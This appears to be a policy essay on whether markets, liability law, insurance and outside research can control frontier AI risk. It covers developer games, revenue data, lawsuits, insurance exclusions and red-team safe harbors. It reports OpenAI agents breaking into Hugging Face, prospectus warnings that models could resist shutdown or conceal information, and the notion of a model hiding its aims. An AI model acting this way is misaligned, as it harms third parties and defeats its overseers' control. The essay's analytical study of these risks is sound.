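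Now suppose that customers, employees and investors penalize any developer that releases early, and that this reduces the value of an early release by s. Against a careful rival, an early release is worth 14 − s, so testing is better when s is more than 4. Against a rival that releases early, it is worth 7 − s, so testing is better when s is more than 3.

| Penalty | Best choice if the rival tests | Best choice if the rival releases early |
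|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 | Release early | Release early |
| Between 3 and 4 | Release early | Test thoroughly |
| More than 4 | Test thoroughly | Test thoroughly |

If the penalty s is between 3 and 4, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the likely result is one careful developer and one that releases early. If they must choose without knowing what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each tests with probability s − 3. With a penalty of 3.5, both would then release early a quarter of the time. Such moderate pressure could reduce accidents, but attackers would still have a careless developer to turn to.

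The penalty needed also depends on how often outsiders notice early releases. If they notice only one in four, the penalty for each one they notice must be more than 16 for the average penalty per early release to exceed 4. A penalty of 16 is already more than the 14 a developer earns by releasing early against a careful rival.

### What the game leaves out

Real developers release models repeatedly, which can help sustain testing. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to profit from the next release compared with this one. Suppose each developer tests thoroughly until the other releases early, then always releases early itself. Continuing to test is worth 10/(1 − δ), and releasing early is worth 14 + 7δ/(1 − δ). Testing is at least as profitable whenever δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57, even without any penalty from customers.

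This works only if each developer can tell whether the other has tested properly, and if both expect the competition to continue on similar terms. A developer that thinks one more advance will give it a permanent lead has much less reason to care about later rounds. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi takes Anthropic's listing prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. He also concludes from it that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that most of chief executive Dario Amodei's proposals for pacing development depend on the rest of the industry joining in.

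A shared reputation weakens the penalty, as it does for chemical companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation. If the two developers in the game split the damage from each early release equally, the total penalty must be more than 8 to make testing the best choice in every case.

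The game also assumes two identical developers, whereas the real market includes makers of free models that may care little about business customers. And it leaves out harm to the wider public. A penalty above 4 makes developers test as thoroughly as customers and investors demand, which may be much less than public safety requires.

### What buyers have rewarded

The clearest case of a large buyer reacting to a developer's safety limits is the American government's move against Anthropic. The company would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Department of War later labeled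 Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department. It said the agreement kept strict ethical and safety boundaries, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. The episode therefore doesn't show that the government chose a supplier without limits. Because the dispute was about permitted uses, it also reveals little about how buyers respond to careful testing. But it shows that a buyer's demands can make a safeguard more expensive to keep. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra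 protection in their contracts.

Businesses have been more favorable to Anthropic, which tells them that it takes safety seriously. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Some may have chosen Anthropic for its caution, but many others probably came for its coding tools, and sales figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

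Business buyers' spending is better evidence than surveys of whether they will pay for safety. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models that anyone can download handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. Buyers evidently pay more for some models and send a growing share of routine work to cheap ones that their makers cannot recall. Neither pattern suggests that many buyers choose a model for how well it protects third parties.

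Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so any of them could probably insist on seeing independent test results. Two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provided about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. SpaceX might hesitate to demand tests because it owns the AI developer xAI, whose customers could then demand the same.

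### OpenAI's revenue before and after the incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during the summer of 2026, so the company's sales offer a rough check on whether buyers punish unsafe behavior. The evidence is poor because OpenAI is not publicly traded and the recent figures come mostly from unnamed sources. The figures are also annualized, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

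OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by the end of February, according to The News International. In August, people familiar with the matter put it above $40 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Late in September, Axios reported nearly $70 billion, again from unnamed sources. That figure was too high, because OpenAI had told investors that its September figure was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

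The source blamed an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales through cloud partners. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) adds that investors had applied 70 percent growth to the August figure of $40 billion. Axios had measured that growth from the start of July. If the percentage was right, revenue was then running at about $29 billion a year (50 ÷ 1.7), which fits the $6.7 billion OpenAI reported for the second quarter.

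| Date | OpenAI's annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | More than $25 billion |
| Start of July | About $29 billion, if growth was 70 percent |
| August | More than $40 billion |
| September | Almost $50 billion |

OpenAI's revenue therefore seems to have grown quickly during the months when its incidents became public. If customers left because of the incidents, new business more than replaced them. But this growth does not show that buyers ignored safety. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and OpenAI told investors that growth sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Revenue might have grown even faster without the incidents. Companies that had built software around OpenAI's models also could not easily switch within weeks.

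Comparing with a similar developer would help, but Anthropic also had incidents that summer. Its revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), after rising 145 percent in the second. Thezvi attributes the slowdown to disappointing models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and concerns about how one of Anthropic's models retains data. Data retention is a safety concern of sorts, but it is about customers' own information.

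### Pressure from employees

Employees can see test results and internal arguments that customers and investors never hear about. They are also hard to replace, so a threat to leave can influence the company's decisions. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* recounts. Their departure gave safety-minded researchers another place to work, but it also added a strong competitor to the race to develop frontier AI.

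Employees can also act together, as they did in an open letter in July 2026. They can use such a letter to warn customers and investors about problems that only insiders could have found. The letter is good evidence of employees' influence only if a company changes a decision because of it, and outsiders can rarely tell why a decision changed.

People who worry about the technology do not necessarily resign. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Staff may stay because they think they can do more good from inside. They also have money at stake. The Paypers expected Anthropic's listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, and a long delay to a new model could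 reduce the value of their shares.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic became the first frontier AI developer to list its shares when it joined the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. The company warned that its models could resist being shut down, conceal information or help people build weapons, and that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that lack them.

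Investors got this information because American securities law requires companies to disclose their risks before selling shares to the public, so the prospectus is partly evidence for regulation. OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, so the public has no comparable document from it.

The disclosures give investors limited information about Anthropic's risks and safety spending. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly include long lists of risks, which help protect them against later lawsuits. The lists describe what could go wrong but don't estimate how likely it is. The draft that Wang and Soni saw did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, and described the returns on that spending as unclear. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6 percent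 of its research computing power in one sample week in July, but investors cannot tell from that figure whether 6 percent is enough.

Demand for the shares was strong anyway. Anthropic raised the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares and priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed 17.1 percent higher on the first day. Investors' main stated worry was whether revenue would justify the cost of computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Estimates of the company's value had fallen earlier in the autumn, after a briefing on its finances and a drop in technology shares. The strong demand doesn't prove that investors disregarded the warnings, since they may have allowed for them in the price they were willing to pay.

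Researchers could test this with an event study. They would use the rest of the market to estimate how a company's share price would normally have moved on the day of the news, and treat any difference from the actual movement as the effect of the news. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares during the summer's incidents, so this method cannot show how the stock market would have reacted to them. It could measure the effect of Anthropic's next serious incident if no other important news came out the same day.

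Even well-informed investors have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day. If one of its models did $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would bear at most 13 percent of the loss. Insurance that covered part of the rest would not close the gap. The risk of human extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one investment to another. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if humanity went extinct.

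Shareholders also have little power over Anthropic's decisions. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that shareholders will have no voice at all, which is slightly too strong because the public's shares do carry votes. The founders' majority protects them equally from investors who want them to cut spending on safety and from investors who want more caution.

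### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can improve safety, an idea they call a "race to the top". A developer adopts a good practice, customers and employees ask its rivals why they have not done the same, and the practice spreads. Anthropic needs powerful models of its own for this, both to study their dangers and to be important enough for others to copy. Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he hoped Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction.

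The best evidence for the idea is that Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within about eight months. A safety framework is a policy on which capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic has also shown that a developer can exercise some caution without losing investors. It delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and still completed a record share sale. If businesses increasingly hand important work to AI agents, they should also pay more for agents that stay under control.

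The opposing case starts with that first framework, which included a promise to pause development if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. The company dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). He argued that the world is no safer if one company stops while the others continue. His reasoning matches the game, in which a developer that tests while its rival releases early gets the worst result.

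Anthropic's finances make a pause expensive. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and it must pay at least $417 billion for computing power whether or not customers use it, according to Yeni Şafak. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic described a continuous series of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, the company released a new version of its Opus model. The timing suggests that Anthropic thinks it has little room to slow down alone, though it does not show that the company tested the model badly.

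The two cases are consistent. Publishing a framework costs little and attracts good publicity, so competitors copy it. Pausing can cost billions of dollars and mainly benefits people who are not customers, so even a developer that believes in pausing may abandon it. Officials can reasonably expect market pressure to improve reliability and data security. The pressure falls short for protection against pathogens or loss of control. It is weak on verifiability because buyers cannot tell which developers provide better protection, and on durability because careful developers fall behind their rivals.

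Better information would strengthen the pressure without any new rule. Large customers could refuse to buy a model unless independent testers had checked its safeguards against misuse, and developers that depend on those customers would probably agree to the testing. This would not influence a developer that gives its model away, because it has no such customers to lose.

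## Liability and insurance

Buyers gain little from safeguards that protect third parties, but third parties harmed by a model can sue its developer. The prospect of paying damages can therefore make a developer take care without a rule written in advance. If a $1 million safeguard would prevent $3 million of expected damage, a developer that expects to pay for all the damage saves $2 million by adding it, even if the government doesn't know the safeguard exists.

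Much of liability's effect depends on what victims have to prove. Under negligence, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm even if it was careful. American courts have long applied strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

### Shavell's four considerations

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard analysis of when liability works better than regulation. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

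The best argument for liability is that a developer knows its own models, test results and engineering costs far better than a regulator does, so it is better placed to choose the cheapest effective safeguard. This advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks, because nobody knows how likely they are and governments may know more about what terrorists are planning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also lists overconfident founders among the industry's problems. A developer that wrongly believes a disaster is impossible will not spend money to prevent it, however large the damages would be.

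The chance of a lawsuit varies with the harm. When a chatbot encourages someone's suicide, the family may find the conversations on a phone. But if someone uses a model to make a pathogen, investigators may never identify the model, and its developer may be abroad. Victims may also choose not to sue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the response and took no part in the lawsuit an advocacy group later filed, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

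Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator would have few to inspect. Litigation can also become expensive. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days of October 2026, and that nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

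Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows that using both liability and safety regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability is too weak when injurers might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Shavell's 1983 draft of the first paper adds that government should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. On this analysis, liability suits AI harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace, and becomes less adequate as harms get larger and harder to trace.

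### A developer that cannot pay in full

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and one of its models has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $100 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.05 percent.

Society's gain = 0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million

The developer's gain = 0.05% × $50 billion = $25 million

The safeguard would benefit society by five times what it costs, but the developer would lose $75 million by paying for it, so it does not buy it. Strict liability would not change this, because the developer still cannot lose more than it has. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, similarly argues in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, and beyond that point the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the harm became.

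The result depends on how much the developer has to lose.

| Most the developer can lose | Its gain from the safeguard | Does it pay $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | No |
| $200 billion | $100 million | It breaks even |
| $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion or more | $500 million | Yes |

The largest developers are now richer than the one in the example. By thezvi's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares, and the listing raised about $81 billion more. The total is slightly above the break-even figure. But the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever was left. Shareholders stand to lose more than the company's cash, since a ruinous judgment would also wipe out the value of their shares.

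Limited assets are therefore a weaker objection to liability for the richest developers than for a start-up with an equally capable model, but the objection applies to the richest developers too when the harm reaches several trillion dollars. The table's figures also hold only if victims always sue and win. If they succeeded only half the time, the developer would need $400 billion at stake to break even.

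### Court cases against AI developers

Most of the prominent cases about physical harm concern chatbots and individual users.

| Case | Allegation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot's design contributed to a teenager's suicide | A federal court let the claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties later settled |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | ChatGPT encouraged suicides and delusions | A California court coordinated 12 cases in February 2026, and more have followed |
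| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case |
| LASST v. OpenAI | OpenAI is responsible for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | An advocacy group sued in September 2026 |
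| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered children | Florida sued in June 2026 and the others in October |

These rulings have been about whether the cases can continue. In the Soelberg case, for example, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the suit duplicated one over the mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death cases among the eight in the motion that led to the California coordination.

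Whether a chatbot is a product is an important open question because product liability law generally does not apply to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Lawyers disagree about what the Garcia court decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the court left the question open. The case settled, so it will not resolve whether chatbots are products.

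Developers have other defenses. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose own model wrote the text. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If that argument succeeds, suing a developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen could also become harder.

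The lawsuit over Hugging Face is closer to the risk of losing control. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws by disabling safeguards and giving its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST must address whether OpenAI knew about the access, and it alleges that employees or officers knew or were willfully blind to it, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, so the case only partly tests how well older law copes with AI.

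LASST wants a court order against further break-ins. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida has asked for a broader order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. Such an order would apply before the next harm occurs and would not depend on the company's ability to pay. It would also require a judge to do much of a regulator's work, but only for one company.

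The chatbot cases are reasonable evidence that existing law can apply to harms to identifiable people, though they do not yet show that victims will win. They are weaker evidence of how quickly the law can respond. According to the National Law Review, the main legal questions are likely to reach appellate courts before the end of the decade. By then, developers will have replaced the models in these cases many times.

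### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil thinks liability could do much more if the law changed. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two gaps in American law. Victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarizes his framework as a combination of strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

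The most original part of Weil's proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is its use of punitive damages. Nobody can collect full damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil proposes to make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a related but smaller harm occurs. People often call these smaller harms near misses, but someone must have suffered a loss and be able to sue.

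If a model from the developer with $50 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, victims could not collect $950 billion of it. With a 0.1 percent chance of that harm, the expected uncollectable loss is $950 million. If the same weakness also had a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller incident with $10 million of damage, a court would need to award $19 billion in punitive damages for the smaller incident ($950 million ÷ 0.05). If the safeguard halved the chance of both events, it would then save the developer about $500 million, the same as society's gain, and the developer would buy it.

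The scheme fails if smaller warning incidents are rare or absent. If the smaller incident had a 0.5 percent chance of happening, the award would have to be $190 billion, nearly four times what the developer has. Weil accepts that liability is unlikely to deter such risks sufficiently. A model that hid its aims until it could act on them might produce no smaller incidents.

Developers might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a measure that halved only the smaller incidents would save the developer $475 million in expected punitive damages but provide almost no benefit to society. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes that courts base the award largely on how much reducing the small harm would also reduce the large one. This is the right thing to measure,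 but a jury would have to estimate it for a disaster that has never happened.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is 1,900 times the damage. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object more generally that tort law should be a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

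Compulsory insurance would be regulation, as would any new statute on strict liability or punitive damages. Courts could adopt strict liability without a statute by treating frontier AI as they treat blasting or keeping wild animals, a comparison Weil makes in Noema. That change would count as non-regulatory, but nobody can rely on it until judges make it.

### Insurers as private inspectors

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful customers less, require customers to pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, or refuse cover until they add a safeguard. If a safeguard cuts a customer's expected loss from $2 million to $1 million a year, the insurer can lower the premium by about $1 million. The customer then benefits immediately, even if it is never sued. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that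 cover AI often simulate a model's use to estimate how frequently it will make mistakes, which amounts to an audit.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company may take less care when someone else pays for its accidents. Trout notes that critics have found insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm where other pressures are weakest, as with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He does not expect the market to offer suitable cover on its own. He favors a law that would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a specialized insurer they owned jointly, and bar each from setting up its own insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although he says it did not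 fund the research.

An insurer's interest in safety is limited by the size of the policy. In the earlier example, halving a 0.1 percent chance of disaster would save an insurer with a $50 million policy just $25,000 in expected claims. No insurer would pay for a serious inspection of a frontier model to save so little.

Insurers might put more pressure on executives personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny directors cover over a safety problem reported internally under the White House Accord. Directors might then fix problems faster, but they might also discourage employees from reporting them in writing.

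### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Insurers sell specialist AI cover, but only in small amounts. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers policies of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay larger claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own money toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A year later, the head of the AI insurer Testudo said that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

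The policies may also omit the most important risks. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An agent that finds its own way out of a test environment could fall outside either kind of policy. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic as telling investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

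Meanwhile, insurers have prepared to remove AI from ordinary business policies. By November 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms that most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three:

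- CG 40 47 excludes physical injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury
- CG 35 08 excludes physical injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work

By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. That figure probably counts many forms more than once, since insurers file state by state. Insurers also may not use the forms they file. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, as AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports, and it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected rapid adoption but said nobody would know how widely insurers were using the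 exclusions until customers renewed their policies. In October the broker Aon estimated that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk was still "silent", meaning policies neither include nor exclude it explicitly.

Insurers avoid risks that they cannot estimate or that could produce many claims at once, so even widespread exclusions would not prove that AI is unacceptably dangerous. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay between about $70 million and $130 million in almost every year. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and suffer from the same failure, it has a 99 percent chance each year of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The average yearly payout is $100 million in both cases, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer. Kevin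 Kalinich of Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one AI provider's error.

Insurers that exclude a risk are not acting as inspectors for it. Exclusions can still encourage caution, because a business that has to pay for its own accidents may use AI more carefully or demand better contract terms from the developer. The market may also recover, as it did when insurers excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies and then built a separate business insuring against them. That history is encouraging for common losses, but not for a catastrophe larger than the industry can pay for.

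### The Price-Anderson system

Insurers also had little experience of nuclear accidents when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act made operators of large reactors buy as much private insurance as they could get, then $60 million, and added $500 million of government money. Today each site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. If the regulator declares an accident extraordinary, victims do not have to prove negligence.

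A similar pool would give AI developers the same reason to watch one another as reactor operators. With five members, each owing $20 billion after any member's disaster, it would provide $100 billion. In the earlier example, if one member installed the safeguard, each of the other four would gain $10 million. Together those four could afford a good inspector, though developers might refuse to show their most valuable secrets to inspectors hired by their rivals.

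The pool would still cover only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. The nuclear pool could also fall far short, since the Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, several times what the American system could pay. Critics therefore see the cap on liability as a subsidy that weakens the incentive to take care. Some insurance officials want the US government to back AI liabilities too, which would raise the same concern.

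The Price-Anderson Act shows that insurance can develop for a new and frightening technology, but it is evidence for regulation because it requires nuclear operators to take part. A voluntary insurance pool for AI developers would appeal most to those most likely to need payouts. Careful developers would have good reason to stay out, since they would be paying for the others' accidents.

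## University and independent research

Insurers avoid risks they cannot estimate, and researchers do much of the work of estimating them. Researchers outside the companies can help control a risk in three ways. They can detect it, as Kevin Esvelt's laboratory did when it exposed gaps in DNA screening. They can invent a remedy, such as a better filter for dangerous questions. They can also study whether other measures work, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care.

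Research cannot make a company act on a finding. A developer that receives an alarming test result can fix the problem, dispute the result or ignore it. Safety methods are a public good, which is the usual argument for funding the research with public or charitable money.

### Models, money and staff

Companies build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 released in 2025, of which companies produced 87, universities produced one, and the two produced five together. Companies also carry out the largest training runs. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims.

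University researchers can study notable models without building them. With enough computing power, they can run and modify any model whose weights are public. But they need the developer's cooperation to learn how a safeguard works in a closed frontier model.

Charitable funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists grants that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of both totals. The figures are often guesses, may count some money twice, and include training and advocacy as well as research, but exclude government money. About a seventh of the 2026 total would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so some of the funding is not fully independent of AI companies.

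These sums are hard to compare with what companies spend on safety, because Anthropic, for example, left that figure out of its draft prospectus. Anthropic's $417 billion commitment to computing power is more than 200 times what the funders expect to give in 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her estimate is rough, and any such count depends on which jobs count as safety work.

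### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model for dangerous behavior usually means trying to make it misbehave, and a developer may treat that as misuse. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests for most of the sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Others chose safer topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it shows that these problems occur but not how often.

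Longpre and his co-authors propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, they suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for testers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching would keep out most impostors, though it might also exclude skilled testers who don't belong to an institution.

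Companies have been slow to offer this protection. In July 2023, leading developers pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. Almost a year after the pledge, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few developers had lived up to it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, a later policy brief, said researchers still could not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) to assess threats to national security.

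Some companies let researchers use their models for free. In 2025 Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 or more in credits, but they still had to follow its standard usage policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI companies to adopt. Adoption is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* points out, so the safe harbor protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have signed up. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

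Published scores can make protection for good-faith testers look better than it is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checks whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against these testers. A developer could satisfy that check by publishing a policy that gives them no protection.

### Reporting and fixing flaws

Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes the finding. AI complicates this because the same trick may work on several companies' models, so a report to one developer can leave the others exposed.

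Many companies also pay for reports through programs called bug bounties. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found about bounties and outside testing up to June 3, 2026. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on many questions.

| Developer | Outside testing before release | Rewards for reporting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, and testers may publish after company review | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, in a private program |
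| OpenAI | Yes, for up to three weeks | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak on five biology questions |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, for up to three weeks | Up to $20,000, in a program open to almost anyone |
| Meta | Yes, length not stated | Up to $30,000, for privacy and security flaws only |
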